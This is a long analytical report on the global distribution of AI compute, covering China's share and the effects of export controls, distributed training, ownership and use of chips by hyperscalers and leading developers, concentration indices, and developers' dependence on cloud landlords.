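Other estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) attributes an older figure of about 15% to Epoch AI. That figure matches the count of known computing clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

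The 5% figure uses chip sales to count chips by owner, wherever the chips are, and omits smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 15% figure is based on where clusters are located, whoever owns them. It dates from early 2025, and China's share has since fallen.

The cluster count covered only about 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the result depended heavily on which sites were publicly known. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, warns that the Chinese numbers are a lower bound. But American companies don't disclose all their sites either, and leaving those out makes China's share look larger.

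ChinaTalk's count of China's chips, described earlier, helps explain the range. ChinaTalk compares it with a world total of 20 million H100e, a later Epoch AI figure than the 15 million for January 2026. Adding the categories one at a time gives:

| Chips counted | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Also other Chinese-made chips | 1.36 million | 7% |
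| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Also chips used remotely abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's ownership estimate, and the third is close to its customs estimate. The last row is close to the old 15% only by coincidence, because the cluster count assigned foreign sites to the countries where they are located. So China has roughly 5% of the world's compute by recorded ownership, 10% by location and 14% by access. Access matters most for what Chinese developers can build, but it is also the easiest for other governments to cut off.

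### Huawei's site at Horinger

The largest Chinese sites are much smaller than the largest American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is a study of one of these Chinese sites, a campus in Inner Mongolia where Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, uses its own chips.

Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and estimated each building's power from its cooling equipment. They excluded the campus's North zone, where the buildings have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four buildings remained, with room for 286 megawatts of computing hardware. Three seemed to be running. Some images showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and others showed coloured ghost images of the fans, a sign that they were turning.

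The images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types and numbers from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after sale. They estimated that the site had 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, and the whole site as about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

This was 7% of Colossus 2 at the time of the comparison, and 5.5% by the end of November, after Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2. Horinger also uses about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, so it can partly make up for less efficient chips by using more of them, but only if Huawei can make enough.

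Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will grow to only 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Other Chinese sites may grow faster. One in the same region, which ByteDance may own and use, already has 123,000 H100e and could reach 388,000 in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Anonymous sources in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* say that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is also planning a site of about one gigawatt in the region, and that part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028. With chips as efficient as Horinger's, a gigawatt would support roughly 480,000 H100e, about a third of what Colossus 2 has now.

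### What export controls changed

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower links, until the United States restricted those as well. ChinaTalk's figures show what Chinese customers probably bought from Nvidia in each period:

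| Period | Main chips | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

The 2023 rules directly limited chips' arithmetic speed. China could still buy a good chip for running models, the H20, but it had a harder time buying good chips for training. Sales of the H20 stopped in April 2025.

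Washington has since allowed some sales of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. But Tom's Hardware reports that the export terms require Chinese buyers to use these chips inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad. A company that follows both instructions can hardly use the chip. Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market.

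The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues against loosening the controls. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029. That many chips would also provide slightly more compute than ChinaTalk's total, which includes the chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

Chinese companies have replaced some of the lost imports with domestic chips, and Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI compute in China. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will still have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about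 1% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

Smuggling replaced more of the lost imports. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest that the amounts are large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

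Many other chips stayed outside China, and Chinese companies used them remotely. The largest tracked site in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100e in January 2026, more than twice as many as the ByteDance site in Inner Mongolia has now. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use foreign chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel to and from China. A reader of the article objected, probably correctly, that chips in a training run exchange data with one another, not with China. The reader suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

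The controls have therefore reduced China's share of the world's compute and moved part of its supply to Southeast Asia, but a large training run is still possible. At 40% utilisation, Horinger's chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days, or in about 70 if software problems halved their speed. Colossus 2 could do 18 such runs in the same 36 days, and the extra compute would let its users try far more ideas and serve far more customers.

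### What a host country can control

The largest planned site in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI will use the chips, but G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, will own them. According to Epoch AI's timeline, the site will reach 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and two million at the start of 2028, which is more than Colossus 2 has today.

The Emirati government can decide whether the site gets land and power, which laws apply to it and, in an emergency, whether it runs. Because a local company owns the chips, the country also has more influence than a country that only hosts a foreign company's building. For instance, it could refuse to renew a lease and give the capacity to someone else.

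The host government can't obtain more advanced chips without American approval. If it seized the site, the United States could stop further deliveries, and the chips already there would soon fall behind. At the current rate, the record for computing power at a single site grows eightfold in 21 months. But a cut-off works slowly, because installed chips keep running. When Nvidia stopped shipping to Malaysia in November, existing data centres there kept their chips.

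The host country has no say in how OpenAI trains its models. But a site that runs a model has to store a copy of it, and even the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. A host government with access to the building might therefore try to steal the model, which could be worth more than the chips because the copy could run elsewhere. Developers can make theft harder with encryption and guards, or by keeping their best models in their home country.

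Location brings other risks. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute but could slow data centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

### Does training need such large sites?

One building at Abilene, an eighth of the site, could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that to train. If general AI took a similar amount, several hundred existing buildings around the world might be large enough for the final training run, though the developer would still need the right method.

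Large sites are useful mainly because developers run many jobs at once. Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor, and each can divide its share among training, experiments and serving customers. Most of this work could be done at separate sites, since two experiments don't need to exchange data every few seconds. A developer's total compute is therefore a better measure of its power than the size of its largest site.

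A single training run can span several sites if fast private cables join them. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its most capable model of 2023, on chips in more than one data centre. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, more developers may do this because it is hard to deliver enormous amounts of power to one place. A company with its own fibre network can do it without changing its training method much, but groups that have only the public internet need a different method.

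### Training over the internet

Distributed training reduces communication by letting each participant work alone for longer. The usual method repeats five steps:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and takes different text.
2. Each trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each subtracts the starting parameters from its new ones, which shows how its copy has changed.
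4. Each compresses these changes by keeping only the largest and rounding them. It saves what it left out and adds it to the next message.
5. The participants exchange messages, average the changes and apply the result to the shared model.

Google DeepMind researchers showed in *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023) that separate groups of chips can train a language model together while communicating rarely. They trained small models of up to 400 million parameters on eight groups of chips, each of which took 500 training steps between exchanges of updates. The models performed as well as those from ordinary training, with 500 times less communication.

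The company Prime Intellect then used a similar method to train a much larger model, INTELLECT-1, on machines across three continents. The training run for Covenant-72B was the largest of this kind when Lidin and colleagues described it in a 2026 report of the same name. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, and software tested each participant's changes before adding them to the model.

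| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Compute, by the six-FLOP rule | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Participants overall | 30 | at least 70 |
| Participants at once | up to 14 | about 20 |

The participants in Covenant-72B each used eight Nvidia B200 chips and trained for 30 steps between exchanges. They sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 12 bits to give each one's position and 2 bits for its value:

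- full set of changes, at four bytes each: 288 gigabytes
- changes sent: 72 billion ÷ 64 = 1.1 billion
- size of the message: 1.1 billion × 14 bits = about 2 gigabytes

Compression made each message about 146 times smaller, and messages were sent every 30 steps instead of every step. Each round had about 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training about 94% of the time.

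The resulting model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained with nearly twice the compute and released in July 2023. This is strong evidence that training across distant sites need not waste much compute at this scale. But the model came out almost three years after Llama 2. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 200 times as much compute as this model did, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 1,000 times as much.

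Recruiting more volunteers would not be enough to close that gap. Participants that train separately repeat some of one another's work, so each additional one tends to contribute less. Each also needs enough memory for the whole model, unless participants split it between them, which requires much more communication. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including the records that guide each update. A model with 640 billion parameters would need about 10 terabytes, or roughly seven servers like those used for Covenant-72B. The participants would then have to be companies and universities with their own small clusters.

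Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Much of its compute goes into having the model attempt tasks, which separate machines can do independently before sending back text and scores. Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way in 2025. If more of the compute behind general AI goes into reinforcement learning, closely linked chips will matter less, but one group of machines will still have to update the model and send out new copies.

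### What a single gaming card can run

A gaming card can run much larger models than it could train from scratch. Developers usually shrink a model by rounding its parameters to four bits each, with a small loss of quality. At that precision, the 31-billion-parameter model in Gemma 4, an open-weight family Google released in April 2026, takes up about 16 gigabytes. That fits in the 24 gigabytes of an RTX 4090 and leaves some room for the conversation. The card has to read the whole model for each token, which limits the model to generating at most about 60 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory and uses fewer parameters per token, so it can run faster on a cheaper card.

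Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* found that models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the standard test scores of the leading models from a year or less earlier. The lag may be longer in everyday work, because small models often do better on tests than in practice.

The best open-weight models are far too large for one card. A terabyte of parameters would fill 32 cards of 32 gigabytes each, or nearly all the memory of a server with eight H200s. Many companies and universities can afford such a server, but few households can. If a developer released the weights of a general AI that size, thousands of organisations could run it within days, while individuals would have to rent a server or wait for a smaller version. Individuals could run general AI at home if Byrnes is right that a much more efficient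 method could fit it on a gaming PC.

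## Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute?

Five American technology companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute use roughly 40% of it. Google and Meta are in both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use and rent most of them from competitors.

### The largest owners

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Analysts call these companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, and Google owned roughly 5 million of them, or a quarter. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself, which account for 3.7 million of its H100e. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e.

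No company publishes a full list of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using financial analysts' estimates, then compares the results with each company's capital spending (on buildings and equipment). For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre sales. But Meta's capital spending grew so fast in 2025 that an 11% share would have meant a smaller fraction of it was going to Nvidia than before. That seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. Microsoft, the largest buyer, has about 21%.

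The combined share is more reliable than the individual ones, because Nvidia's statements limit how far off the total can be. Epoch AI counts a data centre as owned by the technology company even when outside investors own part of it, and it counts chips from the time of sale, which can be months before they start running.

Epoch AI has so far counted every TPU as Google's, but this will soon be wrong. Google has begun to sell TPUs to other companies, and the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That equals more than half of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Some of the new chips will belong to other companies, so Google may design a growing share of the world's compute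 without owning it.

### The largest users

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each leading developer used in December 2025 for research, training and running models, whoever owned the chips:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
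| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The quality of the evidence varies. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used this to estimate the number of chips, assuming that OpenAI rented the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch AI separately estimated 1.64 million H100e from OpenAI's cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which is very close to the estimate based on power.

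Anthropic's figure is based on OpenAI's estimate, given to its investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had a reason to keep that estimate low, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which would suggest even less compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the bill may have been low because Anthropic added most of its compute late in the year, or because it paid less by using many Amazon and Google chips.

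For Google DeepMind, the calculation has three steps:

- chips that Google owned: 4.98 million H100e
- chips already running, at 69%: 3.42 million
- DeepMind's part of those, at 46%: 1.58 million

The 46% is partly guesswork, because Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business but hasn't said how much of either half DeepMind uses. The true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

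Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at the time, assuming that chips start running three months after sale, so the five used 38%. If installation took six months, only about 12 million were running. The five's share would then be higher than 38%, but lower than the roughly half obtained by dividing 6.1 million by 12 million, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta.

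Much of the other compute does work that has little to do with general AI. Meta's recommendation systems, which choose the posts and adverts that people see, used about 0.8 million H100e, more than SpaceXAI had in total. Google runs similar systems and rents chips to outside customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists other likely users, including smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and makers of AI for images, biology and robots. OpenAI's total excludes the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which could raise it by up to a quarter.

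The order has probably changed since then. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's compute has grown by less than its spending, because it paid higher prices for chips it rented at short notice. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo in which OpenAI told investors it expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, but some outside forecasters expected both companies to have 5 or 6.

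### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the squares. The result, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is 10,000 if one company has everything and close to zero if thousands of companies have equal shares. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The index for AI compute depends heavily on whether the shares are of the five developers' compute or of the 16 million H100e running worldwide:

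| Developer | Share of the five | Squared | Share of the world | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total | 100% | 2,219 | 38.3% | 326 |

Four or five companies of equal size would also produce an index of about 2,200. The index describes the race to build the most capable models if these five companies are the only serious competitors. The estimate for DeepMind is uncertain, but this has little effect on the result, since even the top of its range would raise the index only to about 2,450.

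Measured against the whole world, the five contribute only about 330. Other users would probably add little. If each of them were as large as Meta's recommendation systems, there would be about 12, and the total would be only about 650. So no developer is close to using most of the world's compute, and a new competitor could in principle rent or buy plenty of chips, although in practice long contracts tie up many of them.

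Ownership is more concentrated than use. The index is at least about 1,150 for owners, compared with roughly 650 for users. Google's 25% share contributes 625 to the owners' index, and Meta's share of about 11.5% contributes about 130. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own roughly 34%, which adds at least 390 however it is divided among them.

### How long could the leaders keep growing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI calls the part they don't yet use "headroom" and has estimated how long it would last. Suppose the two companies have 20% of the world's compute, slightly more than the 18% in the estimates above. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80%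 within five.

Epoch AI offered this as an illustration, and small changes in the growth rates make a large difference:

| Growth of the two leaders | Growth of the world's stock | Time to reach 40% | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| 3× a year | 3× a year | never | never |

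The second and third rows use a newer figure from Epoch AI, which finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The right rate for the two leaders is less certain. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, and better chips should turn that into almost fourfold growth in compute. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would cancel most of the gain from better chips for those rented at the new prices.

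The leaders would also have to get the chips from other companies. They can outbid other customers or wait for contracts to end, but Google and Meta are unlikely to give up the chips that run their advertising businesses. An 80% share for two companies therefore seems much less likely than a 40% share.

Once the headroom was gone, the leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as the world's total supply. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending on AI would then have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year, even with chips improving. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled every year, it would be $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Developers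 could still improve their models if new chips came more slowly, but one of the main sources of recent progress would weaken.

Financing could slow the growth sooner. The hyperscalers were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI expected their spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, and they would then have to borrow or use their savings. Lenders were willing to take large risks early in the year. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt financing data centres that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year.

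Investors became more cautious in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Anthropic now warns that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late or not at all. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that the company had about $895 billion of spending commitments of all kinds by November, of which about $214 billion was cancellable or depended on conditions such as a supplier raising money.

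A shortage of money would slow the growth of the world's stock of AI compute, but it might not lower the largest developers' share. Chips already in use would keep running, and if smaller cloud companies failed, the largest developers might be able to take over their capacity cheaply.

### Who supplies the suppliers?

The companies that own AI chips depend on a few designers and even fewer manufacturers. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total, and Google's TPUs made up almost a fifth. Those two shares alone give chip designers a concentration index of about 4,600, four times the minimum for owners.

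Designers outside China rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for nearly all their leading AI chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and specialized packaging to join that memory to the processor. Packaging and memory limited the number of AI chips made in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

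A developer can more easily avoid depending on one chip designer than on TSMC. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip of its own, and Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But the chip designers compete for much of the same manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI tracks how Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon divide the supply of advanced processors, memory and packaging. If Nvidia reserves more of the packaging, the others can make fewer chips.

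Nvidia depends on hyperscalers for about half of its data centre revenue, and two of them, Google and Amazon, make large numbers of competing chips. It therefore has good reason to sell to smaller cloud companies as well, which gives developers more providers to rent compute from.

Companies early in the supply chain have power mainly over future supply. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep making chips with those it already has, and chips already installed would keep running, as they do under export controls. A cloud company can cut off a customer much faster, because it controls the electricity, the network and the customer's access to the servers.

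### What could a landlord switch off?

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from its rival SpaceX. The site has about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the time, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent its chips. Later agreements added more chips, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered them all, probably in December 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that the two companies filed. The rental could last into 2029, but either side can give 90 days' notice to cancel, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX could therefore have all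 of its chips back by the end of May 2027.

Anthropic's other large cloud contracts are much harder for it to leave. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes the terms, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the updated minimum payments:

| Landlord | Anthropic's commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
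| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | after a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three amounts even if it doesn't use the chips, though it pays only as the companies deliver them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. So a tenant can lose out by having too few chips or by promising to pay for too many.

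If Anthropic lost the SpaceX chips, it would have to replace several hundred thousand chips in three months, during a shortage, or else do less research and serve fewer customers. At the full price, the SpaceX chips would cost $37 billion a year. Anthropic expects to pay about $46 billion under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, so SpaceX would receive about 45% of the combined bill. Anthropic says that compute it buys on short-term commitments costs significantly more than the rest, so SpaceX's share of the chips would be smaller.

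SpaceX would lose money too, if it couldn't find another customer. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg reported that this was Anthropic. But in June SpaceX told regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers given the shortage", and that it could instead use the chips for its own models. SpaceX has the stronger bargaining position during a shortage, but Anthropic might have it if demand for chips fell.

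A supplier could also act without notice. SpaceX could physically cut the power or block Anthropic's access within minutes, but it would probably face a lawsuit and frighten away other customers, including Google. A less drastic option is to delay new capacity. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's plans from the amount of compute it orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It would be hard to prove that a supplier had put its own needs first if it blamed the delay on late chips or a power shortage.

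If a cloud provider switched off the machines a developer was renting, the developer would still have its model as long as it kept a copy elsewhere. Developers save their progress regularly during training, so an interrupted run would lose only the most recent work. Anthropic has also spent years building software that spreads its work across different clouds and types of chip. This makes it easier for the company to switch providers, but only if another provider has chips to spare.

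Some cloud providers also have financial influence over the AI developers that rent their compute. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and have offered to invest up to $35 billion more. Amazon's part becomes available in stages as Anthropic meets targets for compute capacity under their commercial agreements, and Google's depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. But these investments give them little formal power over how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by business partners.

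Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors through Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases chips in data centres that outside partners run for it. A partner that doesn't develop its own models has less reason to hold back capacity. But Broadcom is one of the main companies leasing equipment to Anthropic, and the AI chips it makes for Anthropic are Google's TPUs, so Anthropic will still depend on a competitor for new ones. Anthropic also still owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

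## Does the cost of compute shut out competitors, researchers and users?

Few organisations can afford enough compute to build the strongest AI models, but several developers still compete closely. Most businesses can buy access to good models cheaply. The cost of compute most affects new developers and university researchers, because they need chips and not just access to models.

### Why one company might end up with the whole market

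A developer pays for research and training before a model has any customers, then serves each extra customer at a fairly low cost. A bigger company can spread the upfront cost over more sales. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than several could. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that AI has a growing tendency towards natural monopoly because the upfront costs are rising so fast.

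Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each spend $20 billion a year on research and training, and that generating a million tokens costs each of them $0.35:

| | Larger developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold in a year | 100 quadrillion | 25 quadrillion |
| Research and training, per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Running the model, per million tokens | $0.35 | $0.35 |
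| Total cost, per million tokens | $0.55 | $1.15 |

If both developers charge $0.70 per million tokens, the larger one makes $15 billion a year and the smaller one loses about $11 billion. The larger one can spend its profit on a better model, which brings in more customers, whose payments help fund the next model. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that rich companies can also reserve scarce capacity years in advance, so a newcomer with money might still find few chips to rent.

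Myers West (2026), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a US Senate committee that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from the smaller cloud company CoreWeave. These agreements total $610 billion.

Growth in the market makes monopoly less likely. Suppose customers spend $120 billion a year on AI models, and half of that pays for running them. The other $60 billion could support three developers that each spend $20 billion on research and training. If each had to spend $40 billion instead, the market could support only one, unless customers also spent more. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether developers' costs or their expected profits will grow faster.

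AI also lacks one of the main forces that made social networks so concentrated. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but ChatGPT becomes little more useful to one person when another uses it. Developers can use data from their users to improve their models, but Korinek and Vipra say this isn't the main way models improve. They worry more about habit, which keeps users from switching, and about developers using their best models to build better ones.

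### Why cloud companies might win either way

In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that cloud companies benefit whether compute is scarce or plentiful. It says scarcity lets Amazon, Microsoft and Google profit from controlling the supply. If better methods make AI cheaper, their own costs fall and people use more AI, still mostly on their machines.

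The release of a cheap, capable model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 was a small test of this argument. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day of share prices is weak evidence, but this is the pattern one would expect if cheaper AI hurts companies that sell chips and helps those that sell products or computing services.

A cloud company can also profit from a developer's success. In 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI entitled it to 20% of OpenAI's revenue and gave it access to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI was also spending over $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services.

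But the argument covers only the cases where compute is scarce or cheap. A cloud company could still lose if customers wanted less AI than it had built capacity for. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, according to Myers West, and they will need a lot of revenue to earn that back.

### Who gets the customers?

Business spending has become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending on AI, estimates how much companies pay each developer for API access, which lets their software send requests to a model. The last row is the concentration index from the previous section, calculated from these three shares.

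| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Concentration index | 2,770 | 4,067 |

The 2026 index is more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. This fits the natural monopoly argument, but market shares don't match companies' compute. Google owns more AI chips than anyone else, yet its share fell by more than half. Anthropic has the largest share, even though it had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025.

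Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and other measures rank the developers differently. Of 162 companies that named the main platform on which they build AI agents, 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's, according to Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026). A company can build on one developer's platform and still spend more on another's models, so this survey and Menlo's don't necessarily conflict. On 30 November, customers of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

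Many customers also use more than one developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. So at least 28.6% paid both, which is about half of those that paid for AI. A customer that already uses two suppliers can easily move work from one to the other.

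SpaceXAI's share of these customers rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month. Kharazian expects it to become a third major competitor, partly because it has so much compute. Its growth shows that the market is open to newcomers, but this newcomer belongs to a company that can build the world's largest AI data centre.

### Chip shortages and falling prices

Chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, which is evidence of scarcity. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Yet the average price customers paid for a million tokens fell 21% in a month, according to Kharazian, although the average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models.

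One reason is that each chip now does more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Even if renting compute cost 30% more, the same amount of work would cost about a quarter less.

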